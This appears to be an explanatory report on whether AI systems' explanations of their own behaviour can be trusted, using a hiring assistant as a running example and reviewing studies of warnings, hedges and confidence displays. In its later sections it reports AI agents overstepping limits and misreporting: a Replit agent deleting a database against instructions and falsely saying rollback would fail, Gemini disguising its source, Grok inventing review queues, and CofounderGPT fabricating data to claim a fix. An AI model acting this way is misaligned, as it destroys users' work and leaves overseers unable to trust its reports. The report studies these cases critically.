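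Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what the researchers told them beforehand. On average, the set of cases explained about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the model's actual performance, while the introduction added about 3 percent. But part of that difference comes from how they measured the gap. Suppose two people both report 70 percent trust, and the model was right on 70 percent of one person's cases and 50 percent of the other's. The first person's trust is exactly right and the second's is 20 points too high, even though neither reacted to the cases. For the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained about 6 percent of the variation and the introduction about 5 percent.

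The participants also couldn't learn from their mistakes, because they never found out which predictions were correct. That may be why their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. Recruiters, too, seldom find out how well a rejected candidate would have done the job, so an employer can't assume that months of using the assistant will teach recruiters when to doubt it.

Two studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review suggest that a fault warning is more useful when it describes the situations in which an AI system tends to fail. When Spearing and colleagues (2025) warned people about AI as a source of information, people trusted AI less, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before. When Cabrera and colleagues (2023) described the situations in which a system tended to fail, people caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately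 in three areas.

Descriptions of an assistant's specific errors probably help because, unlike a blanket warning, they apply to some answers more than others. A recruiter who reads "The assistant often miscounts experience when jobs overlap" knows to reread the résumés that list overlapping jobs.

### Why warnings may fail

Habituation occurs when people stop noticing something they see repeatedly. Bo and colleagues worry that this could happen with their own disclaimer, which they call "alarm fatigue", and suggest that designers vary the wording or show a warning only when errors are especially likely. Their participants took a median of under ten minutes to finish the session. The medical students judged three cases, and Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had one conversation. These experiments therefore tested warnings while they were new. A recruiter who sees the same sentence above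 300 rankings may respond to it less, but none of these experiments measured the size of that decline.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, claims to have found evidence of habituation and of a "transparency paradox" in which disclaimers make people trust AI more. In his survey, 52 respondents read short paragraphs of advice on finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, while others had one at the end in small or bold type, or in a banner at the top. Respondents rated how much they trusted each paragraph and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

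The study included the control condition needed to test the paradox, since 99 of the 378 responses were for paragraphs without a disclaimer. But Todkar does not report how trust differed between paragraphs with and without one. Average trust across all conditions was 3.94 out of 5, which doesn't show whether disclaimers raised or lowered trust.

The ratings of influence are no more helpful. Respondents who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for those who had seen one, so the question evidently measured something other than the disclaimer's effect. Todkar's evidence for habituation is that banners on the AI paragraphs scored 3.11, which is 0.01 below the score for no disclaimer. Testing for habituation would require comparing people's responses to early and late exposures, which the paper does not do.

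The paradox that disclaimers can increase confidence rests on open-ended comments. One respondent said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. These comments show that some people read disclaimers as a sign of honesty, but not how many do or whether it changes their decisions.

The classroom experiment found a related effect. Before using the tutor, some students read its full instructions or a summary of its goals and restrictions. Compared with students who had read an unrelated text, they expected the tutor to be more helpful, and their opinion of it fell further after they used it. A statement that includes a system's limits can apparently raise expectations, at least when it also describes what the system does well.

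Warnings about explanations may be especially easy to misread this way. If the hiring assistant wrote "I may be wrong about my own reasons", a recruiter could conclude that it had examined itself and would admit to a bad reason when it had one. A notice from the employer, placed outside the assistant's reply, would probably give less of that impression, though no one appears to have compared the two.

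People may also understand a warning, believe it, and still be unable to correct for the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues offer several untested explanations for this. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not change how understood, validated or cared for participants felt. Earlier research on marketing found that flattery can influence people even when they recognise it as insincere. People may also accept that a bias affects users in general but doubt that it affects them personally. A label may even make people feel they understand the system, which could lead them to rely on it more.

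An explanation warning doesn't give the recruiter the information she would need to make a correction. A driver who knows that her speedometer reads 5 miles per hour too high can subtract 5. The recruiter learns only that the stated reason may not be what lowered A's ranking. She doesn't learn what else did, or by how much. She may go on using "A has less experience" because it is the only reason she has.

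### Will the model add its own disclaimer?

Employers should not count on the model to supply a warning. The best figures come from medicine. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of models' answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025. For interpretations of medical images such as chest X-rays, the share fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025.

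Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, seem at first to contradict this. In July 2025, they put 227 questions from real patients to four widely used models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and 97 percent of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional.

The two studies counted different things. Reis and colleagues put disclaimers and referrals on a single scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice to seek care, and recorded only the highest level in each answer. "You should make an appointment with your GP" counts as a referral even if the model never mentions its own limits. Their patients also described undiagnosed symptoms and asked for advice, so a referral was a natural part of the answer. Models may therefore have largely stopped adding statements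 such as "I am not a doctor" while still telling people to see a doctor.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* recommends requiring disclaimers in all medical answers. The experiments on generic warnings give only weak reason to expect that this would protect patients much. With a referral, the patient at least knows what to do next. The equivalent for a recruiter would be a specific check, such as comparing the dates of A's last two jobs with the assistant's count.

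Neither study counted caveats about a model's account of its own reasoning, so we don't know how often models volunteer them. An employer that wants every recruiter to see the same warning has to display it in its own software. That also avoids the problem in the classroom experiment, where the instruction to add a disclaimer may have changed the advice.

### Writing and testing an explanation warning

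An explanation warning is easy to display, and the indirect evidence gives some guidance on how to word it. The warning should specify what is in doubt, because a recruiter who reads "AI can make mistakes" has to guess whether the ranking, the facts or the stated causes might be wrong. It should also be as specific as the employer's own tests allow. An employer that had swapped names on many applications could write: "These reasons do not show whether the applicant's name affected the ranking. In our tests, changing only the name reversed 4 percent of rankings." The percentage is invented.

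The employer could test whether such a warning works by asking recruiters to predict what would reverse a ranking. Recruiters would be randomly assigned to see no warning, a generic warning, a general warning about explanations, or the specific warning with the test result.

The employer should also record whether the warnings lead recruiters to reject good rankings, a side effect that would not show up in a study of the explanation alone. Repeating the test after several weeks of ordinary use would show whether recruiters still respond to the warnings.

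Such a test needs many people if the effect is small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual significance level, the number of people required in each is roughly:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Detecting a Cohen's d of 0.15 takes about 700 participants per condition, which is the number Ibrahim and colleagues recruited. An employer with 40 recruiters can gather many judgements from each, which helps, but a small pilot that finds no difference would still be weak evidence that there is none. The assistant's supplier is better placed to run the test because it can do so across many customers.

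## Does it help when the explanation says how sure the model is?

Unlike a blanket warning, a statement of confidence can differ from one answer to the next, so it could show the recruiter which rankings to check first. That works only if the assistant is wrong more often when its stated confidence is low, and if she reads the statement as the designer meant it.

### Words, numbers and colours

The hiring assistant could hedge its reply ("I'm not sure, but B seems stronger"), print a number ("62 percent confident"), or colour the words it is least sure of, as in one guardrail that Bo and colleagues tested. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, point out that even experts often misread numbers and charts of uncertainty. People tend to find hedged wording more intuitive, although it is less precise.

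Small changes in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4 percent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 percent of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's", and 92 percent of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". Most speakers would probably not expect such a gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure". It may be due to chance, because the published rates are all multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Even so, a developer who picks a phrase to mean "70 percent" can't assume that readers will take it that way.

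Confident wording is a problem when the answer is wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on about 65 percent of confidently worded answers. It estimates how often someone will rely on a confident mistake by multiplying this rate by the rate at which a model gives overconfident answers. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model it evaluated, the estimate was nearly 10 percent.

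### Where the estimate comes from

One source is the probabilities that a model computes for each possible next token. If the assistant has to reply with a single letter, A or B, software can read off the two probabilities and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

confidence in B = P(B) ÷ (P(A) + P(B))

If the model gives B a probability of 0.72, A 0.18, and all other tokens a combined 0.10, its confidence in B is 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 0.80.

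A model's confidence is harder to measure in longer replies because many sentences can express the same answer, and each gets only part of the probability. A common solution is to show the model its proposed answer in a second run, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the measure of confidence.

Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If B comes first in 17 of 20 runs, the agreement is 85 percent. This doesn't require access to token probabilities, but it takes 20 runs instead of one, and free-text answers have to be grouped by meaning before counting. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2024.

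The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model how sure it is, but the reply is also generated text and has the same weakness as any other self-description. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier comparisons that found such statements less accurate than confidence estimates based on token probabilities.

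All three methods estimate how strongly a model favours an answer, not whether its explanation is faithful. Suppose the assistant puts B first in all 20 runs because of A's name, but gives the reason as "A has less experience". Agreement is 100 percent, yet the explanation leaves out the factor that decided the order. In another case, B might come first in only 11 of 20 runs, with the assistant correctly explaining that the candidates were almost level and that experience made the difference. A recruiter who sees "95 percent confident" below a list of reasons could easily think the number applies to the reasons too.

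### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge a model's accuracy from its explanations. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. Participants never saw the models' confidence as a number.

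The researchers compared people's estimates with confidence read from the models' token probabilities. To measure calibration, they sorted the estimates into bins of similar confidence:

calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of estimates in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − share of answers right in the bin|

Suppose someone estimates that each answer in half of a set has a 90 percent chance of being right, and 70 percent of those answers are right. They estimate a 60 percent chance for each answer in the other half, and 60 percent of those are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

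They measured discrimination by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Model that answered | Whose confidence | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | People's, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
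| | People's, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | The model's | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | People's, default explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | The model's | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| | People's, default explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

When people read the models' default explanations, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, so the explanations left out useful information that was already available.

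In a second set of experiments, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. More confident wording and longer explanations both raised people's estimates. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest replies had about nine words and gave no reasons. People's AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies, so there is no evidence that the extra text helped.

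The rows for matched wording come from a simulation. Participants saw each level of wording regardless of the model's internal confidence, although UC Irvine's (2025) summary of the study describes the two as linked. Steyvers and colleagues afterwards kept only the estimates where wording and confidence matched. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match when the model's confidence was 65 percent or less, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65 and 75 percent, and "sure" when it was above 75 percent.

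They chose these cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same data, which makes the figures look better than they should. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, both still better than with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and less formulaic hedges gave similar results. No participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the study can't show whether people would learn to rely on such wording or start to ignore it.

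Matched wording improved participants' estimates but not their answers, because they could know when to doubt the model and still not know the right answer. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82 percent of the time. When they chose something else, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. The recruiter is better placed because she can go back to the résumés.

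### Why even random hedges can help

To test hedges, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resources they liked, and most also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions.

For one group, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose the hedged replies at random, so the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

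| Replies shown | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' answers correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% | 0.76 |
| Half with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 72.8% | 1.24 |
| Half with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% | 0.96 |

The accuracy figures are statistical estimates from *I'm Not Sure, But…*, and the agreement rates for wrong answers and the d′ values are calculated from them. First-person hedges significantly improved overall accuracy, but impersonal ones did not. The breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it before collecting the data.

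Random hedges seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones by making them more careful with all the replies. In the first-person group, hedged answers were no easier to judge than unhedged ones, with a d′ of about 1.3 for both. But this group agreed with only 56 percent of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67 percent in the group that never saw hedges.

The most likely reason is that people checked the replies. Those in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34 percent of hedged replies and 23 percent of unhedged ones. In written comments, 13 participants said that the system's uncertainty had prompted them to search. However, the difference in searching between the groups was not statistically significant.

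People who had no AI did best, with 74.2 percent of answers correct, and nearly all of them searched the internet. They did best partly because the AI search engine given to the others was only 50 percent accurate. Their result also means that the hedges mostly offset errors the AI had caused.

Participants wanted to use the system less when it hedged in the first person. Their desire to use it averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A supplier that wants recruiters to keep using its assistant therefore has a reason to prefer the wording that protected people less.

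### One sentence about the reasoning

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested statements of confidence or doubt about the model's reasoning rather than about its answer. They showed 68 people six factual questions, each with a model's answer and a step-by-step rationale. Some rationales ended with a confident sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning", some with a doubtful one such as "I am not fully sure about my thinking process", and some with neither.

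Participants accepted 91 percent of answers without an added sentence, and their trust in the information averaged 3.97 out of 5. These figures rose to 96 percent and 4.14 with the confident sentence and fell to 84 percent and 3.75 with the doubtful one.

The answers seem to have been right every time, though this is not explicit in the paper. The experiment varied whether the rationale was correct, but not whether the answer was. In the printed example, the flawed rationale places Miami in California and still concludes, correctly, that the city is not on the West Coast. If all the answers were right, accepting every one was the best strategy, and the sentence expressing doubt only made people reject good answers. The experiment shows that such a sentence is persuasive, but not whether it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

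It is still useful evidence about explanation warnings, because the added sentence was about the reasoning but changed how often people accepted the answer. A warning about the assistant's reasons could likewise make the recruiter less willing to accept its ranking.

### A fluent explanation or a bare probability?

If explanations tend to persuade, an employer might do better to replace them with a number showing how sure the model is. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared the two on visual puzzles and LSAT logic questions.

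In the first experiment, 27 students solved puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

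In two larger experiments, a separate group of 20 students saw each display. Every student saw ten AI answers, six right and four wrong. The probability display showed a number for each possible answer, so students could also see which option came second.

| Task and display | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Students' answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
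| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The 57.0 percent is calculated from the two rates beside it. On the puzzles, students who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many errors as those who saw explanations. This is weak evidence that showing probabilities works better. The differences in correction rates across all four AI displays were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanations also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a specialised network trained on such puzzles, and the researchers chose a separate set of puzzles for each display. DCNet's errors may have been easier to correct.

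To correct the AI, students had to reject its answer and then find the right one among eight options. A low correction rate therefore does not show whether they missed the error or noticed it but couldn't solve the puzzle.

On the LSAT questions, by contrast, students were significantly more accurate with ChatGPT-5's explanations than with any other display. Cohen and colleagues had asked the model for a sentence or two on each possible answer, which may have helped students compare the options. Students who saw the explanations still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

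Another difference is that ChatGPT-5 wrote the LSAT probabilities as part of its reply, while DCNet's came from its internal scores. ChatGPT-5's probabilities were often very high when its answer was wrong, so readers could not use them to find the errors. Students who saw them did no better than students who saw only the answer.

DCNet's numbers were more informative than the students' results suggest. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if software had accepted DCNet's answer whenever its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and used the student's answer otherwise. This rule would have been right 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the students. The calculation reused the same students' answers, so it is not an independent test, but it suggests that the students did not make full use of DCNet's numbers.

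Telling people why a system is unsure may not help them either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions averaged 5.78 out of 7 both with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and with no explanation. Their confidence rose when the AI's certainty was high. In the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether players switched answers, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent.

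An employer should test an assistant's confidence estimates before showing them to recruiters. If the assistant is right about as often when it reports 90 percent confidence as when it reports 60 percent, the number is useful at most as a reminder to check the answer, and it could lead a recruiter to skip checking. A ranking of applicants has no known correct answer, so the test might use a narrower task that does, such as judging whether an applicant meets a stated minimum of experience.

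### Could a cue show whether the explanation is faithful?

None of these experiments displayed a measured estimate of faithfulness. The sentence that Sun and colleagues added came closest, but they assigned it as part of the experimental design, without measuring whether the stated reasoning had produced the answer.

A real faithfulness cue would need a separate test. Karvonen and colleagues offer a possible starting point: they trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. A similar model might estimate a 70 percent chance that changing A's name would reverse the ranking. The employer could collect many such predictions, rerun the rankings with the names changed, and check whether about 70 percent of the rankings given a 70 percent estimate reversed. The AUC would show whether the estimates were higher for rankings that reversed than for those that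 did not.

Even an accurate estimate of this kind would cover only the changes it had been tested on. A low estimated risk for names would not rule out an effect of A's address or résumé format. The recruiter would also need to see the estimate separately from any confidence in the ranking, labelled with what it predicts, such as "chance that changing the name would reverse this order". If the employer can rerun every ranking with the name changed, it can show the recruiter the results instead of an estimate for names.

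## When should a model decline to explain itself, and what should it offer instead?

An employer that has not run such tests could have the assistant decline to give the cause of its ranking. Sarkar proposes a reply in which the model first states that "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour". It then offers to help the user justify, rationalise or evaluate its earlier answer, and gives example arguments for and against that answer, followed by the label "This is not an explanation of my previous response."

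Suppose candidate A holds a certificate that the advertisement lists as an advantage, and candidate B doesn't. The hiring assistant's version of the reply would give B's three extra years of experience as an argument for the ranking and A's certificate as an argument against it. The recruiter would learn about the certificate, which "A has less experience" left out. She still wouldn't know whether A's name affected the ranking, but the reply wouldn't give her the impression that she did.

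Sarkar did not test this reply. He argues from four related findings:

- Readers understand a text better when they ask themselves questions such as what they have understood so far.
- People judge logic more accurately when an AI system phrases its explanations as questions.
- Technology that sparks conflict in a discussion improves critical thinking.
- Users pick up a conversational system's vocabulary and grammar after seeing its output once.

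These findings make it plausible that a few sentences can change how people think about an answer, but none of them concerns a system that declines to explain itself.

The experiment by Palod and colleagues is closer to the second half of the reply, because one group saw arguments for and against each answer. The arguments seemed to help on average but to hinder participants who already knew the solution. A recruiter who can read both résumés may be in the same position, since matched arguments for and against can make a clear case seem evenly balanced.

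The arguments could also undermine the refusal. If the assistant declines to explain the ranking and then mentions B's longer experience, the recruiter may take that as the real reason, despite the label.

### Three kinds of refusal

If an assistant tells a recruiter "I can't answer that," the recruiter doesn't know whether the assistant has no reliable answer, the employer wants the answer kept private, or the whole question is off limits. The recruiter would need a different reply in each case.

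| What the assistant declines to do | Sample reply | What the recruiter learns |
|---|---|---|
| State the cause of the ranking | "I can't verify why I ranked A lower. A's résumé shows four years of relevant work and B's shows seven. A has the certificate listed as an advantage, and B doesn't." | Facts she can check, and that the cause is unconfirmed |
| Disclose hidden material | "I can't share the ranking instructions your company gave me. The recruitment systems manager can." | That instructions exist, and whom to ask |
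| Answer at all | "I can't discuss rankings." | That she must look elsewhere, but not where or why |

The model gives the first reply because evidence is missing, so the employer could replace it after testing what affects the rankings. Its wording is also safer than Sarkar's, because "I can't verify" is a weaker claim than "I am incapable", which may be false.

The second reply concerns information that somebody has and could release, such as the employer's instructions or a stored reasoning trace. Releasing it wouldn't show what caused the ranking. If the instructions favour applicants who live near the office, somebody would still have to rerun the ranking without those instructions to find out whether they caused A to rank below B. An honest reply might therefore need both refusals, one for the instructions and one for the cause.

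Declining to answer at all makes sense when any useful answer would do harm, such as when an applicant asks the employer's chatbot how she compared with another named applicant. If the recruiter asked for the same comparison, declining would withhold facts from résumés the recruiter is entitled to read.

Giving a false explanation is worse than any of these refusals. Common Dreams (2026) describes how Google's Gemini used stored "personal context" about a user and then claimed to have inferred the information. The model's reasoning included a remark that it could not "divulge the source of my knowledge". Plainly refusing to disclose the source would have left the user uninformed, whereas the claim of inference gave the user a false belief about where the information came from.

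### When the system gives an account anyway

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building a web application with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, reports that the agent deleted his database of executive contacts after nine days of work. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had already told the agent to make no changes, and that he also accused it of fabricating reports and user data.

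Tom's Hardware reported that when Lemkin pressed the agent for an explanation, it said it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment", "panicked" and run database commands without permission. It also told him that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the data. Lemkin later wrote, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work".

The data was recoverable and the agent's statement was false, but accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it himself and suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known what was possible. The Spanish post credits Replit.

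Some of the agent's statements were easier to check than others. A log could confirm which commands it had run, and trying the rollback showed that the feature worked. But no record of actions could confirm that the agent had "panicked". People often give panic as the reason for a mistake like this, so a model trained on human writing could easily produce the word regardless of what had happened inside it.

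Journalists nevertheless repeated parts of the account as if a witness had given it. Tom's Hardware wrote that Replit "admitted" these things. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* stated as fact that the changes could not be rolled back, although it also quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying the company had backups.

The way Lemkin questioned the agent may have shaped its confession. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin even asked the agent to write a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff. Goedecke argues that people should not force a model to admit its mistakes. A confession written on demand is poor evidence of a motive, because the demand is part of the input that produced it.

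Sarkar's reply might have kept Lemkin from reading that the agent panicked, but it would not have prevented the false statement about the rollback. That statement was about what the software could do, not why the agent had acted, and Lemkin could have lost the data if he had believed it and stopped trying. Refusing only "why" questions therefore does not prevent some of the most damaging errors a system can make about itself. When asked about recovery, the agent should check the product's documentation or try the feature. If it has done neither, it should say so.

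Masad's announced updates instead limit the damage an agent can do, whether or not its explanations are accurate. Fortune lists automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

Grok, the chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, gave even less consistent accounts the following month, after the social network X briefly suspended its account on 11 August 2025. When users asked Grok why, Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory answers. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that Grok linked the suspension to its statements about Israel and the United States, and accused Musk of "censoring me". NDTV quoted another reply, in which Grok stated that it "was never suspended" and that a screenshot of the notice was fake. Amin (2025), in *Why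 Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Was Suspended On X*, reports that Musk called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that even Grok did not know the reason.

One of Grok's replies began well by stating that the reason for its account's suspension "remains unclear" because neither X nor xAI had given an official statement (The Hill, *Grok account briefly suspended on X*, 2025). But it then cited what "Grok itself claimed" in posts that had since disappeared, which made the chatbot's own earlier output look like a second source.

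The case for declining is stronger here than in the hiring example. Researchers disagree about how much a model can report of the computation behind its own answers, but the suspension was X's decision, made outside the model, so even perfect introspection could not have revealed the reason. Unless someone had supplied that reason in its input, Grok could only guess or repeat what people were posting. A better reply would have been: "I have no information about why X suspended this account. X would have to tell you."

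People can also trust a system's confession that it invented something too much. The incidents in Common Dreams come from a study by the Center for Long-Term Resilience, which collected nearly 700 cases users posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. In one, Grok's replies over several months described nonexistent queues and human teams reviewing a user's edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. When the user confronted Grok, it replied that this had been a sustained misrepresentation. The user took the reply as an admission of deliberate lying and concluded that Grok was "clearly programmed like that".

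Grok correctly confessed that the review process did not exist. But the confession was generated text, like the descriptions of the queues, so it is weak evidence of any intention to deceive. The same applies to an agent called CofounderGPT, which repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault and then invented data to support the claim. It explained, "I was rushing to fix the feed so you'd stop being angry." The false data is documented, but the only evidence for the motive is the agent's own explanation. The study relied on what users chose to post, so it cannot show how common such exchanges are.

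### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI (2025) publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave, though it acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully match the description. The rules below come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. The August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", so the current guidance may differ in ways that matter here.

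The October version asks the assistant to be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". A false statement about a rollback clearly fails that standard. When the assistant's actions have many side effects, OpenAI wants it to summarise the main ones and provide a more detailed audit trail if the user asks.

That list does not include the causes of an answer, although OpenAI writes elsewhere in the document that the assistant should explain its thinking clearly. Under OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty, the assistant should use phrases such as "I don't know" when it has no leading guess, and "I think" when it has a guess that could well be wrong. When asked about the ranking, an assistant following this guidance could say "I think A's shorter experience counted against her", which is a hedged causal claim, not a refusal.

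OpenAI's rules on confidential material are stricter. Privileged information may include the model's hidden reasoning and instructions from OpenAI or the company using the model. The assistant must not reveal this information without permission, even in paraphrase, and normally should not confirm or deny that confidential instructions exist. An employer that wanted the assistant to give the sample reply about "the ranking instructions your company gave me" would have to authorise it to mention those instructions.

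OpenAI normally prefers a refusal to a lie, but it treats revealing confidential information as worse than lying, whether by omission or outright. Its example is a strictly confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". If a user asks whether the instructions include that word, the assistant should refuse to say. If the user asks whether it recognises the phrase "Never use the word", it should give a vague answer. If the user then demands a yes or no on whether it has seen the phrase recently, the approved answer is "NO".

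OpenAI's reason is that a refusal can itself reveal information. If the assistant refused only when a user correctly guessed part of the instruction, the user could guess word by word, treat each refusal as confirmation, and eventually reconstruct the whole text. OpenAI expects such questions to be extremely rare in normal use. It also forbids the assistant from lying to protect instructions that are only implicitly confidential.

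A developer can still tell a model to deceive users in more ordinary ways. In another example, a company tells its chatbot, Fred, to deflect when asked whether it runs on GPT-4, or to say it doesn't know. OpenAI approves the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred", but warns that using a model to mislead people may violate its usage policies.

These exceptions make honest refusals harder to interpret. If a model may say "I'm not sure" to protect a secret, the recruiter can't tell whether "I can't verify why I ranked A lower" reflects a lack of evidence or conceals an instruction about where applicants live.

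The employer can reduce this problem by not marking its ranking instructions as confidential. OpenAI's rules then forbid the assistant from quietly applying them in a way that would mislead the user. The employer could also give recruiters the ranking criteria directly, so they would not have to depend on the assistant for them.

OpenAI commits to being transparent about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. It encourages, but does not require, companies that build products on its models to do the same. How much the recruiter can find out therefore depends largely on her employer, which may be legally required to give reasons whatever the developer's rules allow. Developers' rules differ, and Anthropic publishes its own in what it calls a constitution, so an employer should read the rules for the model it has bought.

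### Should developers train models to deny self-knowledge?

A developer could train a model to answer every question about its reasons with the same denial, such as "I cannot know why I gave that answer." This would prevent many invented explanations. Lemkin would not have read that the agent panicked, and Grok's users would have received one answer instead of several. The recruiter would not get an agreeable "yes" to a leading question. The developer could also test the rule easily by rewording the question many times and counting the replies that departed from the denial.

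The main objection is that the denial would be no better grounded than the stories it replaced. A statement is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The relevant ratio here is:

P(denial | the model has no useful self-knowledge) ÷ P(denial | the model has some)

If training makes the model give the denial every time, both probabilities are 1 and so is their ratio, so reading the denial should not change what the recruiter believes. A model trained always to claim full insight into its reasons would also give her no information.

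Sarkar's proposal has the same difficulty, because on his account anything a model writes about its own output is just more output, and that must include the sentence "I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour". If readers should believe that sentence, the reason is his argument about how language models work, not the fact that a model wrote it.

The employer can avoid this by displaying a fixed notice written by someone who knows what testing has been done, such as "We have not tested what affects individual rankings." The recruiter would then rely on a person's statement about a fact the employer can document. The software would still have to recognise which questions should trigger the notice, and it would sometimes get that wrong.

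A uniform denial would also suppress the useful information that Mayne, Kang and colleagues found in self-explanations. For instance, if the assistant had misread a date on A's résumé, a bare denial would hide the mistake that an explanation could expose. Sarkar's two-part reply does better because the wrong date might appear among the arguments for the ranking.

Many "why" and "how" questions can also be answered without introspection. The recruiter might ask how the assistant added up B's years of experience, and it could redo the sum in front of her. She might ask why A's portfolio is missing from the comparison, and the log could show that the assistant never opened the file. A model trained to treat every such question as a request for self-knowledge would turn away people trying to check its work.

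If an assistant refuses every question about the wording of its instructions, its refusals reveal nothing about what they contain, which is what OpenAI wants. But when an assistant declines to explain a ranking, it should tell the recruiter something about the state of the evidence, so its refusal has to change when the evidence does. If the employer later reruns a ranking with A's name changed and the order reverses, the assistant should report that result, and a denial it was trained to give would get in the way. Sarkar expects more concrete decision-support tools to replace disclaimers like his over time.

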